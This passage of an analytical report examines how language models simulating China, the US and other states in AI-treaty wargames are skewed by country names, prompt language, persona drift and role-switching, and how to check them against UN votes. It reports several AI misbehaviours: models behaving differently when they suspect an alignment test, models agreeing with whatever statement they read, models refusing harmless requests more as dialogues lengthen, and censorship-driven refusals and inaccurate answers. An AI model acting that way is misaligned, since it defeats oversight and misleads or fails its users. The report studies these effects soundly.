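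The cooperation questions most resemble treaty decisions because they ask whether a state should join, keep or enforce an agreement. Every model recommended the cooperative option to each of the five countries more than 75% of the time, though generally less often to China, Russia and India than to the United States and the United Kingdom. If current models share this tendency, a simulated China that accepts a draft agreement is weak evidence that Beijing would, since the model would recommend cooperation to most countries in most cases.

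These swaps can't show whether the models are wrong about any country. The United States has used force abroad far more often than China in recent decades, so a country's name is relevant evidence that a model's answers should reflect. Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know the correct answers. A swap measures how much the name changes a model's answers, and a planner needs the countries' recorded conduct to judge whether the change is in the right direction.

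*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall, found that the region named in a simulated air conflict had no detectable effect on how often language models struck civilian targets such as hospitals. Drinkall ran 90 conflicts among six unnamed nations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. For each model, he set ten in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and kept the rest of the scenario identical. The choice of model mattered more. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90.

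Drinkall did find regional differences in strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations. Gemini ordered 82% more of these strikes in the Middle East, and 56% more in Eastern Europe, than in the South China Sea. Llama ordered 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. With only ten runs per model in each region, he could easily have missed other moderate effects. A region may evoke weaker associations than a named country, but he ran no version with named countries to test this.

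### Asking in Chinese

A planner could also ask the question in Chinese, reasonably expecting the model to draw more on Chinese writers. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the prompt's language affects models' opinions. The current version covers five Chinese models, five American ones and one from the French company Mistral. Each model answered questions on seven disputes between the United States and China, in English and Mandarin and in two framings, 64 times for each combination, giving 19,712 answers in all.

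The two framings deal with the tendency of some models to agree with whatever they read. One question states that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its reverse swaps "preserve" and "undermine". The researchers score answers from −2, most favourable to China, to +2, most favourable to the United States. Agreeing with the first statement therefore counts as +1 and agreeing with its reverse as −1. They then calculate two numbers for each model:

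lean = (score on the statement + score on its reverse) ÷ 2

swing = |score on the statement − score on its reverse| ÷ 2

A model that agrees with both statements has a lean of 0 and a swing of 1, so it has no position. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second has a lean of 1 and a swing of 0. Mistral Small and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus had the same swing, 0.22, but Mistral's lean was close to zero and Qwen's was −0.73. Planners could use this method by asking the simulated government whether it would accept the draft agreement in some runs and whether it would refuse it in others.

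All eleven models became more favourable to China when questioned in Mandarin, by 0.84 points on average. Asking the same questions in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so most of the change is specific to Mandarin. The average gap between the American and Chinese models was 0.87, so asking an American model in Mandarin changed the answers about as much as switching to a Chinese model. Guey and colleagues caution that with one model per developer, they can't separate the effect of a model's country of origin from other differences between companies.

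The gap between American and Chinese models also depended on the topic. It was 1.50 on Taiwan and 0.14 on the dominance of the dollar. On technology and semiconductors, the topic closest to an AI treaty, the American models leaned 0.87 towards the United States, while the Chinese ones averaged almost exactly zero. The Chinese average may be near zero partly because ByteDance's model declined to take a side in 48% of its answers on technology.

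Multiple-choice questions are an odd way to find out what a model would write, and Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, used ordinary writing requests instead, such as a letter, a report outline or the plot of a novel. They drew 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from some 13,400 news articles in both countries. Combining these with 100 templates, three framings and two languages gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models, and another model graded how favourable each text was. For the issues about China, the results were:

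| Model | Entirely positive, English | Entirely positive, Chinese | Mostly or entirely negative, English | Mostly or entirely negative, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

Most of the remaining texts were neutral. Lim and Röttger compared the influence of language with that of the developer's country by measuring the distance between patterns of answers, where zero means identical. Changing the language produced an average distance of 0.066 and changing the developer's country 0.056, a small but statistically significant difference. Language mattered most on issues about China, including its push for self-reliance in technology, while the developer's country mattered more on many issues about the United States, such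 as its influence in Latin America.

Neither study asked a model to predict what the Chinese government would do. A model that answers in Mandarin may defend China's objections to foreign inspectors more sympathetically and still be wrong about whether China would let inspectors in.

### Training text or later training

Lim and Röttger suggest that differences in training text may explain the effect of language, though they didn't test this. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested whether a model's national leanings come from the corpus. They used seven small open models, three Western and four Chinese, each before and after post-training. The models read short accounts of incidents, such as a military aircraft shot down after crossing a border, and chose which of two countries had acted more justifiably.

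Six of the seven pre-trained versions showed little preference. The pre-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China, although it was trained mainly on Chinese-language text. After post-training, it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The odds were about 77 to 1 against the United States and only 2 to 1 against Indonesia. A simulated China built on this model would therefore treat an American proposal very differently from an Indonesian one. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it.

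The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Six of the seven models moved in the direction of their developer's country, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger support, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the pre-trained models may have had leanings that a forced choice did not reveal. Switching the prompt to Chinese had no consistent effect in their test, but it shifted the answers of all the newer models that Guey and colleagues used.

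Pretraining and post-training probably both matter, as in the dispute over why simulated nuclear leaders escalate. If Marks and colleagues are right that a model can play many characters and that post-training mainly refines one of them, a prompt in Mandarin could bring out a different one, though this is a guess. Because developers change post-training between releases, a planner who has measured the effect of a country label on one model should measure it again on its successor.

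### Whether a Chinese model plays China better

A model built in China may have advantages in playing the Chinese government, because it has probably read more Chinese text and its developers know the country's politics from the inside. But those developers also work under rules that their American competitors don't face. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes measures on generative AI that the Chinese government issued in 2023. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before release, and 238 services did so in 2024.

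Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered protests, dissidents, Taiwan and ethnic minorities, and included 30 less sensitive topics. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

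The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on less sensitive topics, which counts against explanations such as weaker technology or different customers. Refusals differed less between English and Chinese prompts to the same model than between Chinese and American models. Lim and Röttger found that language mattered slightly more than origin, but they measured how favourably a model wrote, while Pan and Xu measured whether it answered, so the results need not conflict. Pan and Xu could only compare existing models, not vary the rules, so they don't claim that the rules caused the refusals. That explanation does fit ChatGLM, whose version in the study came out before the rules took effect.

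*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which was inspired by Pan's research, studies a shift in models that also read images, from refusing questions to answering them in the state's terms. A planner would notice if a model playing China refused to discuss a hidden data centre, but might mistake a fluent official answer for a forecast.

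Assigning a Chinese model a role doesn't reliably remove these limits. In a study of more than 1.4 million texts written by four Chinese models, the persona changed how often a model refused, with systematic differences between male and female personas. Personas also made the output more toxic than the models' default, by amounts that varied widely between models. Although the tests concerned offensive language rather than diplomacy, they suggest that a planner who casts a Chinese model as a vice-premier should check how the role affects its refusals as well as its opinions.

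Another problem is that Beijing's public line differs from its private calculation. For the draft agreement, that calculation would include how far behind the leadership thinks China is, which military sites the inspectors might see, and whether Washington would keep its side of the bargain. Chinese models are probably good at the public line, because state media and official documents repeat it constantly. They have less material from which to learn the private calculation, since censorship removes much of the domestic argument that might reveal it. A frank simulation could also conflict with the rules, because showing a Politburo that planned to sign the agreement and hide a computing cluster would probably hurt the nation's image.

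American models have the opposite weakness. They can readily describe in detail what Xi Jinping privately wants, because foreign analysts have published many such accounts, but those analysts were mostly guessing. A planner could have one American and one Chinese model each write a public statement and a secret decision every turn, much as Kenneth Payne separated signals from actions in his nuclear game. The Chinese model's public statement would probably be the most useful of the four texts. If the two secret decisions matched, that may be because both models learned from the same foreign analysts.

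### Framing that a neutral tone leaves in place

Most of these experiments measure tone, meaning how favourably a model rates or describes a country. Even a courteous description can have a Western-centric framing, meaning that it describes another state's aims using concepts and sources that come mainly from the United States and Europe. For example, a model playing China may describe the Chinese government respectfully and still reason about its aims as a Washington think tank would.

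An American viewpoint is easy to miss when it is built into the action menu. In the Taiwan exercise that Solopova and colleagues used, all five of the American player's economic options are forms of pressure, up to a complete halt in chip exports. The instructors graded sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party as the mildest, below a 10% cut in chip exports. Chinese leaders could well reverse that order, since the sanctions target the Party itself and a small cut in chips mostly costs money. A planner who used these grades would be measuring escalation as American instructors see it, even on turns when the model played China.

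The number of options also matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force in the two-option questions that Jensen and colleagues asked, but mostly chose to threaten force once they added that as a third option. A list of responses to the draft agreement that omits a familiar Chinese move, such as welcoming the initiative and proposing that the United Nations take it over, will push the simulated China into accepting or refusing.

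A prompt can also frame a scenario through its assumptions about what states want. In Jensen and colleagues' alliance questions, a state can balance against a rising power, side with it, leave others to do the balancing, or seek dominance. These are the standard choices in realism, a school of international relations that explains how states behave by their pursuit of power and security. One scenario describes a rising power that builds up its military and founds regional institutions reflecting its "suspected desires" to overturn the established order. China is the rising power in several of the pairings. The description is written from the viewpoint of the established powers, though it doesn't specify who suspects these desires. Drinkall likewise gives nations types such as "revisionist" and "status-quo".

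Realism has followers in Beijing too, so it is not simply a foreign theory when applied to China. But it leaves out the Communist Party's concern with keeping power at home. A leadership that put this concern first might reject foreign inspectors for reasons unrelated to the balance of power. It might also accept limits on AI because it saw the technology as a threat to political control, even if those limits weakened its position against the United States. A briefing that defines China's interests as catching up and avoiding attack rules out both possibilities before the game begins.

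The briefing's sources have a similar effect. Even if a planner collects ten fair-minded English-language reports on China's AI policy, they will mostly address American questions, such as who is ahead, whether Beijing would cheat and what would deter it. The draft agreement has the same problem. It presents extinction as the danger and inspection as the remedy, while a Chinese official might first ask whether a freeze would lock in the current distribution of chips, which favours the United States. Replacing the American model with Qwen would not help much, because although Qwen's opinions lean towards China, it would still be given the same briefing and the same options.

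### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to brief the model with Chinese-language documents. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state-media articles in many languages, which planners could search for Chinese writing about AI. The paper classifies the outlets using an existing typology of state media but doesn't assess whether the articles are true. These articles would add official Chinese concepts and priorities to the briefing, but not the government's private calculations, because governments use state media to publish their official positions. A model briefed this way might state China's positions more accurately without getting better at predicting what China would do.

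Documents may also change the model's choices less than planners expect. Elbaum and Panter added a 50-word summary of research on escalation to the prompts of a small Mistral model playing nations in a crisis, which reduced average escalation by 8%. Asking the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted reduced escalation by 57%. More documents could have a larger effect, but the way the planner asks for the decision may still matter more than the documents.

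Switching to Chinese documents changes both the content and the language. To separate the two effects, the planner can run four versions of the simulation, with the same documents in Chinese or in English translation and the question in Chinese or English. If the model's reply to the draft agreement depends on the language of the question and hardly changes with the documents, the planner has reproduced the shift that Guey and colleagues found and has learned nothing new about Beijing.

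Country experts can correct faults that documents don't fix. They can regrade the moves on a menu, add missing ones, name the ministries that would resist inspections, and rewrite a briefing that assigns China the wrong fears. But the simulated China will then largely reflect the experts' opinions, which the planner could have asked for directly. Most of the experts available to a Western government are also outsiders. Experts disagree too, and if two of them write persona prompts that lead to opposite replies, the result depends on which expert was chosen.

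Another remedy is to mask the names. Drinkall left his nations anonymous so that associations with real countries would not influence the models' behavior. This removes the bias, but also the knowledge a planner needs to predict what Beijing will do. Masking is also hard to do well. Bladon and Bent found that invented names could still trigger the bias if they sounded Chinese or English. A description can identify a country just as easily, since a one-party state that ranks second in AI and lacks advanced chips is almost certainly China.

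Masking is more useful as a measuring tool. The planner could run the draft agreement with the name "China", then with "Country B", and then with the American and Chinese names swapped, so that the United States trails and lacks chips. Suppose the simulated government accepts in 30% of runs as China and in 60% as Country B. The name then accounts for a gap of 30 percentage points, and the planner has to find out whether the gap reflects knowledge of how China negotiates or only what outsiders write about it. The planner could start with the model's stated reasons. If it refuses because China "never accepts foreign inspectors", the inspections of China's chemical plants show that it is repeating a stereotype. If it cites particular negotiations, the planner can look them up. Averaging the two figures would be a mistake, because there is no reason to think that Beijing's true odds lie between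 them.

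## Staying in role over a long exchange

The country's name and the briefing shape a simulated government's first answer, but a treaty negotiation runs for many turns. A model told to bargain hard for China may drift back to its default manner and be drafting friendly compromises by the fifteenth turn. Researchers have studied this drift mostly in models playing fictional characters, shoppers and therapy patients, and seldom in models playing countries.

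### Why a hard bargainer softens

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far other characters are from the helpful Assistant that post-training produces. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes. The roles differed most in how much they resembled the Assistant. Consultants and reviewers were close to it, while hermits, bards and ghosts were far away. In Meta's Llama 3.3, the traits nearest the Assistant included patient, diplomatic and generous, and the most distant roles included the zealot and the narcissist. A courteous ambassador is therefore probably easy for a model to play, but a simulated diplomat could also become less firm while sounding almost the same.

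Lu and colleagues tracked drift in the opposite direction. Their models had no assigned role and moved away from the Assistant, mostly in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about AI self-awareness. The wording of the latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply came to the Assistant, and requests for limited tasks, such as editing or writing checklists, kept replies close. Treaty talks are full of similar requests, such as shortening an article or listing the points still open, so the drafting may pull a simulated Beijing towards the Assistant, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

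Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested directly whether models return to their default behaviour. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and asked each character more than 100 questions. In half of the dialogues they interviewed the character about itself, and in the other half they asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. As the dialogues went on, the models showed less knowledge of the character, kept less closely to its style and became less consistent, especially in the dialogues about tasks. Their answers to a standard personality questionnaire also moved away from the character's known profile and towards the answers they gave when playing no character.

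The questions came from a fixed list, so nobody was arguing with the character or coaxing it. The dialogues also fit within each model's context window, so the model could still read the persona prompt. Models can evidently drift out of a role over a long exchange even without pressure.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. When a model writes the next word, it gives each earlier piece of text a weight, called attention. In a small Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the opening instructions dropped sharply each time the other speaker took a turn and stayed nearly flat while the model wrote its own reply. They acknowledge that this measurement shows only a correlation between drift and falling attention, but raising the attention on the instructions also made the model follow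 them better.

One study measured how chatbots drift from their instructions by having two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. Over 200 conversations with a larger Llama 2 model, the copies followed their own instructions less and less. They also began to follow their partner's instruction, which they had never seen. If a designer tells the model playing the United States to be warm, the model playing China may gradually become warm too.

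### Taking the other side's part

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied whether language model agents stay in role while bargaining. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly sales in which one agent bought a car, a hotel room or industrial supplies from another and each had private aims. A judge model looked for cases where an agent dropped its role and talked like its partner. In one negotiation, the customer's agent began proposing a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted.

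In the sales conversations, models began speaking for the other side in 5% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and the product. On average, this started between the seventh and eighth turns. GPT-5 did it in 2% to 10% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about two-thirds. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates may not carry over, but the gap is a good reason to test a model before giving it a role. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers checked only those for role switching. A planner who only counts signatures on the draft AI agreement would miss the same problem, because the simulated China may have been speaking for Washington when it signed.

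Buyers lost their role more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the training data contain more text from the company's side. If models have likewise read more about arms control from the American side than from the Chinese, a simulated China would be more likely than a simulated United States to lose its role, though this is only a guess. Models lost their role much less often in doctor-patient conversations, perhaps because the relationship has a clear hierarchy. Two rival powers negotiating as equals would lack that hierarchy.

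In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave copies of GPT-3.5 different nationalities and had them discuss survey questions on international relations in groups of five. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. When one agent disagreed with the other four in a debate, it changed its private answer 46% of the time, and 88% of those changes brought it into line with the group. However, about 15% of agents changed their answers even when all five had agreed beforehand, so perhaps a third of the dissenters' changes were noise.

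Listing the participants' nationalities was enough to make the first speaker change its stated view before anyone else had spoken. Agents also claimed another nationality in about one message in 200 when instructed to collaborate, and in about one in 5,500 when instructed to debate and hold their ground. The abstract gives the opposite overall conclusion, that debate made the agents less consistent, so the study is poor evidence on which instructions work better.

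### What small lapses do to a forecast

Suppose a simulated China has a 97% chance of staying in role on each turn, independent of the other turns. Its chance of staying in role for a whole run is then 74% over 10 turns, 54% over 20 and 30% over 40. If the simulated United States is equally reliable, the chance that both stay in role for 20 turns is 30%. For one player to stay in role through 95% of 20-turn runs, its chance per turn would have to be about 99.7%.

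Suppose also that the model playing China accepts the draft agreement in 20% of the runs where it stays in role and in 80% of the runs where it lapses. The planner would then see acceptance in 48% of all runs (0.54 × 0.2 + 0.46 × 0.8), more than twice the in-role rate. Discarding the runs with a lapse doesn't fully remove the bias, because the hardest negotiations may also cause the most lapses.

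Real lapses are probably not independent. A lapse stays in the conversation history, where the model reads it again on every later turn, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lapses became more likely as conversations grew. If the chance of staying in role were 0.99 per turn for the first ten turns and 0.95 for the next ten, the chance of a clean run would still be 54%. But about four in five of the spoiled runs would have their first lapse in the second half, when negotiators settle the terms, compared with about two in five at a constant rate.

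### Measuring drift

Reading the transcript is a poor way to find drift, because each step can look reasonable. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured consistency in three ways, using small models that played patients, students and conversation partners:

- *Prompt-to-line* consistency is the share of a player's lines that fit its persona prompt.
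- *Line-to-line* consistency is the share of lines that contradict nothing the player said earlier.
- *Question-and-answer* consistency is how often the player's answers to test questions match those the persona prompt implies.

A small Google model playing students scored 0.93 for consistency with its own earlier lines but only 0.51 for consistency with its prompt. A simulated government could likewise drift far from its assigned role without contradicting itself.

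*SPASM* (2026) describes a way to follow this as it happens. The program asks the persona the same questions before the conversation and at several points during it, including what motivates the persona. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and calculates:

drift at turn t = cosine distance between the answer at turn t and the answer before the conversation

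The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the answers diverge. Adding up the distances over the turns gives one score for the whole run.

A planner could ask the simulated China what it fears most in the treaty and what it would never accept. It is best to ask in a separate copy of the conversation, as Li and colleagues did, so that the questions don't influence the talks. Comparing embeddings of the answers could miss a change from "we can never accept this" to "we can now accept this", since the sentences share most of their words. A few multiple-choice questions about specific treaty articles would catch it.

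### Four things that look alike

Suppose a model playing China rejects foreign inspectors for twelve turns and welcomes them on the thirteenth. The model may have drifted out of its role, but a government can also have good reason to change its position, and models have other tendencies that produce conciliatory answers.

| What happened | What the transcript shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The position softens, and no event explains it | Give a fresh copy the original persona prompt and a neutral summary of the talks; it still rejects inspectors |
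| Refusal | The model stops playing or answers as an AI | Count these turns separately, and try another model |
| Moralising in character | Speeches about shared humanity, often alongside hard moves | Look at the first turn; the speeches are already there |
| A legitimate change of mind | The player cites a concession or a new fact | Delete that event and replay the talks; the rejection returns |

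Using a fresh copy is the most useful of these checks. It would help show, for example, whether the DeepSeek model that acted against its value sheet in the four-laboratory race had drifted or was responding to the state of the game. However, a summary leaves out any trust that built up during the talks, and trust can influence real delegations too.

A refusal can be a sign that a model is drifting out of its role. In the dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran, models refused more harmful requests as the conversation went on, until they behaved much as they did without a character. In the interviews they also refused more harmless requests. If a model playing Beijing refuses to continue the exercise, a planner should not record this as Beijing refusing to sign a treaty, whatever caused the refusal.

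A model that moralises nominally stays in its role but gives milder advice. Lu and colleagues produced this effect by pushing a model's activations towards the Assistant persona while it played an extremist willing to commit violence for the environment. The push changed its recommendations from vandalism and sabotage to boycotts and reports to regulators. The cooperative explanations that Solopova and colleagues found fit moralising better than drift. Their models wrote both rounds in a single answer, so the falling agreement in the second round isn't good evidence of drift either.

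### Self-interest as a difficult part

Some roles go wrong from the first line. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of the time continue scenes as 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Judge models started from a score of 5 and subtracted points for behaviour that did not fit the character. The average scores were:

| Moral level | Average score |
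|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Scores fell most between well-meaning characters and those who were self-interested but not malicious. A government bargaining over its own security is closer to an egoist than to a villain, so this is the relevant result for planners. Among villains, traits such as hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had some of the worst scores. A model playing a China that signs the draft agreement and hides a data centre would have to portray all three. Letting the models reason before they answered did not help.

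Yi and colleagues blame safety training for weak villain portrayals, but they compared different models rather than the same model with and without it. Other models did the scoring and may share the same blind spots. The best and worst villains were both Chinese models, GLM-4.6 at 2.96 and Qwen3-Max at 2.33, with Claude Opus 4.1 near the bottom at 2.48. Choosing a Chinese model to play China therefore does not ensure that the role won't come out too soft.

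### When the model treats the talks as a test

A model may also realize that the talks are not real. Researchers often state this in the prompt, and even when they don't, a crisis that arrives in neat turns with a list of options looks like an exercise. Realizing this could change the model's behavior a lot. In Chupilkin's experiment with twenty models, adding one sentence about an alignment test cut their stated willingness to start a war by about two-thirds. But those models were told about a test, and a model that only suspects one may react less strongly.

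Whether a model knows it is acting seems to matter less than whether it thinks someone is assessing its values. Yi and colleagues told models either that they were the character or that they were playing the character, and the villains scored 2.61 with the first wording and 2.60 with the second. Human players also know they are in a game, but they rarely think the game is a test of whether they are safe to employ.

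An AI treaty may be the subject most likely to cause this confusion. Developers test models on whether they support human control of AI, and the draft agreement's preamble says that superintelligence would kill everyone. A model asked whether China should accept limits on AI could easily treat this as a question about its own values and answer as a well-behaved Assistant. That would probably push the simulated China towards acceptance for reasons unrelated to the Chinese government.

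The planner can check whether the model's view of its own situation affects the outcome by running the same negotiation with three openings: one that calls it an exercise, one that presents it as a record of real talks, and one that doesn't mention the matter. If acceptance differs between them, the model's view is affecting the outcome. The reasoning a model writes before each move may also mention a test, but the lack of a mention proves nothing. Asking the model outright in the middle of the talks is a bad idea, because in Lu and colleagues' conversations, messages that pressed a model to reflect on itself were among those that moved it furthest from its usual character.

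### Reminders, checkers, red lines and training

The easiest countermeasure is to repeat the persona prompt. Li and colleagues inserted it again before the other speaker's messages, which worked well late in a conversation but used up space needed for the conversation itself. They compared this with their own method, which raises the persona prompt's share of the model's attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This worked better early in a conversation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. Both methods also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge.

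Reminding models of their role reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their models of the role at every step and regenerated replies that departed from it, yet simulated patients with depression still tended to be "cured" after a few turns. In the sales conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at least 64% of the time even when agents were told not to take on their partner's role. Requiring each agent to state its role in a separate field with every message cut the failure rate to about 9%, but Shekkizhar and colleagues tried this only with GPT and Claude models, so the figure excludes the model with the worst record. Refreshing the role every few turns made the conversations disorderly.

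Reminding a model twenty times that it is "a hard bargainer" could dominate its play, as the descriptions of executives did in Pham and colleagues' AI race. It is safer to repeat China's aims and the facts of the situation, and let the model decide how hard to bargain.

A second model can check each turn and send back lines that are out of role. The judge in the sales study agreed with human reviewers on 91% of conversations. If a checker were right on 91% of single turns and the player lapsed on 3% of them, then in 1,000 turns it would catch 27 of the 30 lapses and wrongly flag about 87 good turns. Roughly three in four of its flags would be mistaken. Many of the mistaken flags might be on concessions, since a checker told to expect a hard bargainer would tend to treat a concession as out of role. Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too, since the people who rated dialogues for Abdulhai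 and colleagues agreed with one another only about 70% of the time.

Fixed red lines take some decisions away from the model. For example, a program can block any move that lets foreign inspectors into Chinese military sites, so the model can't drift into allowing inspections there. But the planner then learns nothing about such inspections from the simulation, because the planner has already decided the outcome. Red lines are useful for positions that are well supported by outside evidence and are not the subject of the study.

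Models can be trained, not just prompted, to stay in role. Abdulhai and colleagues scored each reply for consistency with the persona and used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. Consistency with the prompt rose by 58.5% when the model played conversation partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and it held up as dialogues grew longer. They trained one small model from Meta, and they warn that the method may penalise justified changes of mind. In a treaty simulation, it could teach the model never to accept an offer.

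Developers may meanwhile make it harder for models to stay in role. Lu and colleagues propose keeping a model's activations within the Assistant's normal range, which cut harmful replies to hostile persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering test scores. If companies build this into their products, zealots will be harder to simulate, and perhaps hard bargainers too. Pushing a model away from the Assistant is an unattractive remedy, because models that Lu and colleagues moved this way invented life stories for themselves, and some of those moved furthest wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

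### Consistency without caricature

A model under constant pressure to stay tough may stop negotiating. Yi and colleagues describe a scene between two scheming fantasy rulers in which Claude Opus 4.1 replaced their manipulation with insults, rage and physical threats. They suspect that safety training penalises deceit more heavily than ordinary aggression. A model playing Beijing could fail in the same way, denouncing every American proposal when a real delegation would quietly trade a concession on reporting for one on chips.

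The government's aims and its sense of which losses it can't accept should stay constant, but its position on each article should be able to change when the other side offers something. The planner can test for this by having the simulated China list its demands before the talks and then replaying the last turns with better and better American offers. The reminders or the checker are too strict if it still refuses after Washington has met every demand on the list, and too weak if it accepts when Washington has offered nothing.

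## Simulated leaders and states checked against recorded decisions

A model can stay in role as a government for a whole negotiation and still make choices the real government would not. Comparing its choices with recorded decisions tests this directly. Researchers have had models simulate votes in the United Nations and the European Parliament, as well as the outbreak of the world wars.

### The majority baseline

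Most recorded votes in international bodies are yes votes, so a high score is easy to get. If a country votes yes on 90 of 100 proposals, a program that always answers "yes" is 90% accurate. This is the majority baseline, and matching it is no evidence that a model can predict votes.

Suppose a model correctly predicts six of the ten refusals but also predicts a refusal on 12 of the 90 proposals that the country accepted. Its accuracy is 84%, below the program's 90%, but only the model gives a planner any warning of a refusal. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by averaging the share of correct answers on each kind of vote, so the program scores 50% (100% on yes, 0% on no) and the model scores 73% (87% and 60%). The contested votes matter most because a planner with a draft AI agreement mainly wants to know who would refuse it.

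### Votes in the Security Council

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, gave models the text of Security Council drafts from 1994 to 2024 and told them to vote as the representative of one member. Of the 17,430 votes in the collection, 17,020 were in favour, 391 were abstentions and only 16 were against, so always answering "in favour" would be right 97.6% of the time. GPT-4o was right on 92.2% of the votes used for testing. Those came from the later part of the record, where the mix may differ a little, but GPT-4o probably did worse than it would have by always answering "in favour".

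GPT-4o's balanced accuracy in predicting votes was 67.7%. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3%, because there are three kinds of vote. The paper's main text gives the 67.7% figure for a different task, predicting whether a draft passes, while the appendix gives it for predicting votes. The appendix is almost certainly right, because a simple text classifier scored exactly 33.3% on the same task. Since nearly all the votes were in favour, GPT-4o must have got more than nine in ten of those right, so its accuracy on abstentions and votes against averaged about 55%. The reported precision implies that when it predicted an abstention or a vote against, it was right only about one time in ten.

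GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so Liang and colleagues could compare its results on earlier and later votes:

| GPT-4o as a Council member | Votes before the cutoff | Votes after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 52.8% |

Raw accuracy hardly changed, but the model's success on contested votes fell from about 55% to about a third. Some of the fall may be noise, because the test probably included only about eight votes against, and each one can move balanced accuracy by about four points.

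A larger flaw for planners is that the collection must leave out most vetoed drafts. A permanent member vetoes a draft by voting against it, and permanent members have cast dozens of vetoes since 1994, but the collection contains only 16 votes against. The United States voted in favour of at least 1,147 of the 1,162 drafts. Planners can use these votes to check whether a simulated China abstains at the right times, but the votes are of little use for checking when a simulated China or United States would veto.

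GPT-4o also did worse on votes about drafts from Western states (53.7% balanced accuracy) than on drafts from other states (69.0%). An AI treaty proposed by the United States would be in the harder group. Naming the sponsors in the prompt raised overall balanced accuracy only slightly, from 67.7% to 68.4%.

The results were better when the question was only whether a draft would pass. About 95% of the 1,978 drafts in that set did. GPT-4o identified 66% of the drafts that failed, and 71% of the drafts it predicted would fail did. It did as well on drafts from after its training cutoff as on earlier ones. Many failures may be easy to predict from the subject, since a draft about a war in which a permanent member has a stake is an obvious candidate for a veto. Liang and colleagues did not test a harder baseline, a program that repeats each country's last vote on the same subject. It would probably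 do well because the Council renews many of the same mandates year after year.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) had four models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, a small Mistral model and Alibaba's Qwen3, vote as each of the five permanent members on 66 drafts that the UN Security Council did not adopt. A country's score rises by 1 when the model votes yes and the country had voted no, falls by 1 in the reverse case, and changes by half a point when the mistake involves an abstention. The models made the United States, Britain and France more supportive of the drafts than they had been. A simulated United States with this lean would accept treaty terms that the real one would block, which is as serious an error as misjudging China.

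The score measures the direction of the errors, not their number. If a model wrongly has China support ten drafts and oppose ten others, the errors cancel and China's score is zero. Choi and colleagues also told the models that one veto had defeated a resolution the Council had actually adopted, and asked which member had likely cast it. The answers concentrated on Russia. The researchers count this as bias, but a diplomat who knew only that someone had cast a veto might well guess Russia too.

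### What models support when they play no country

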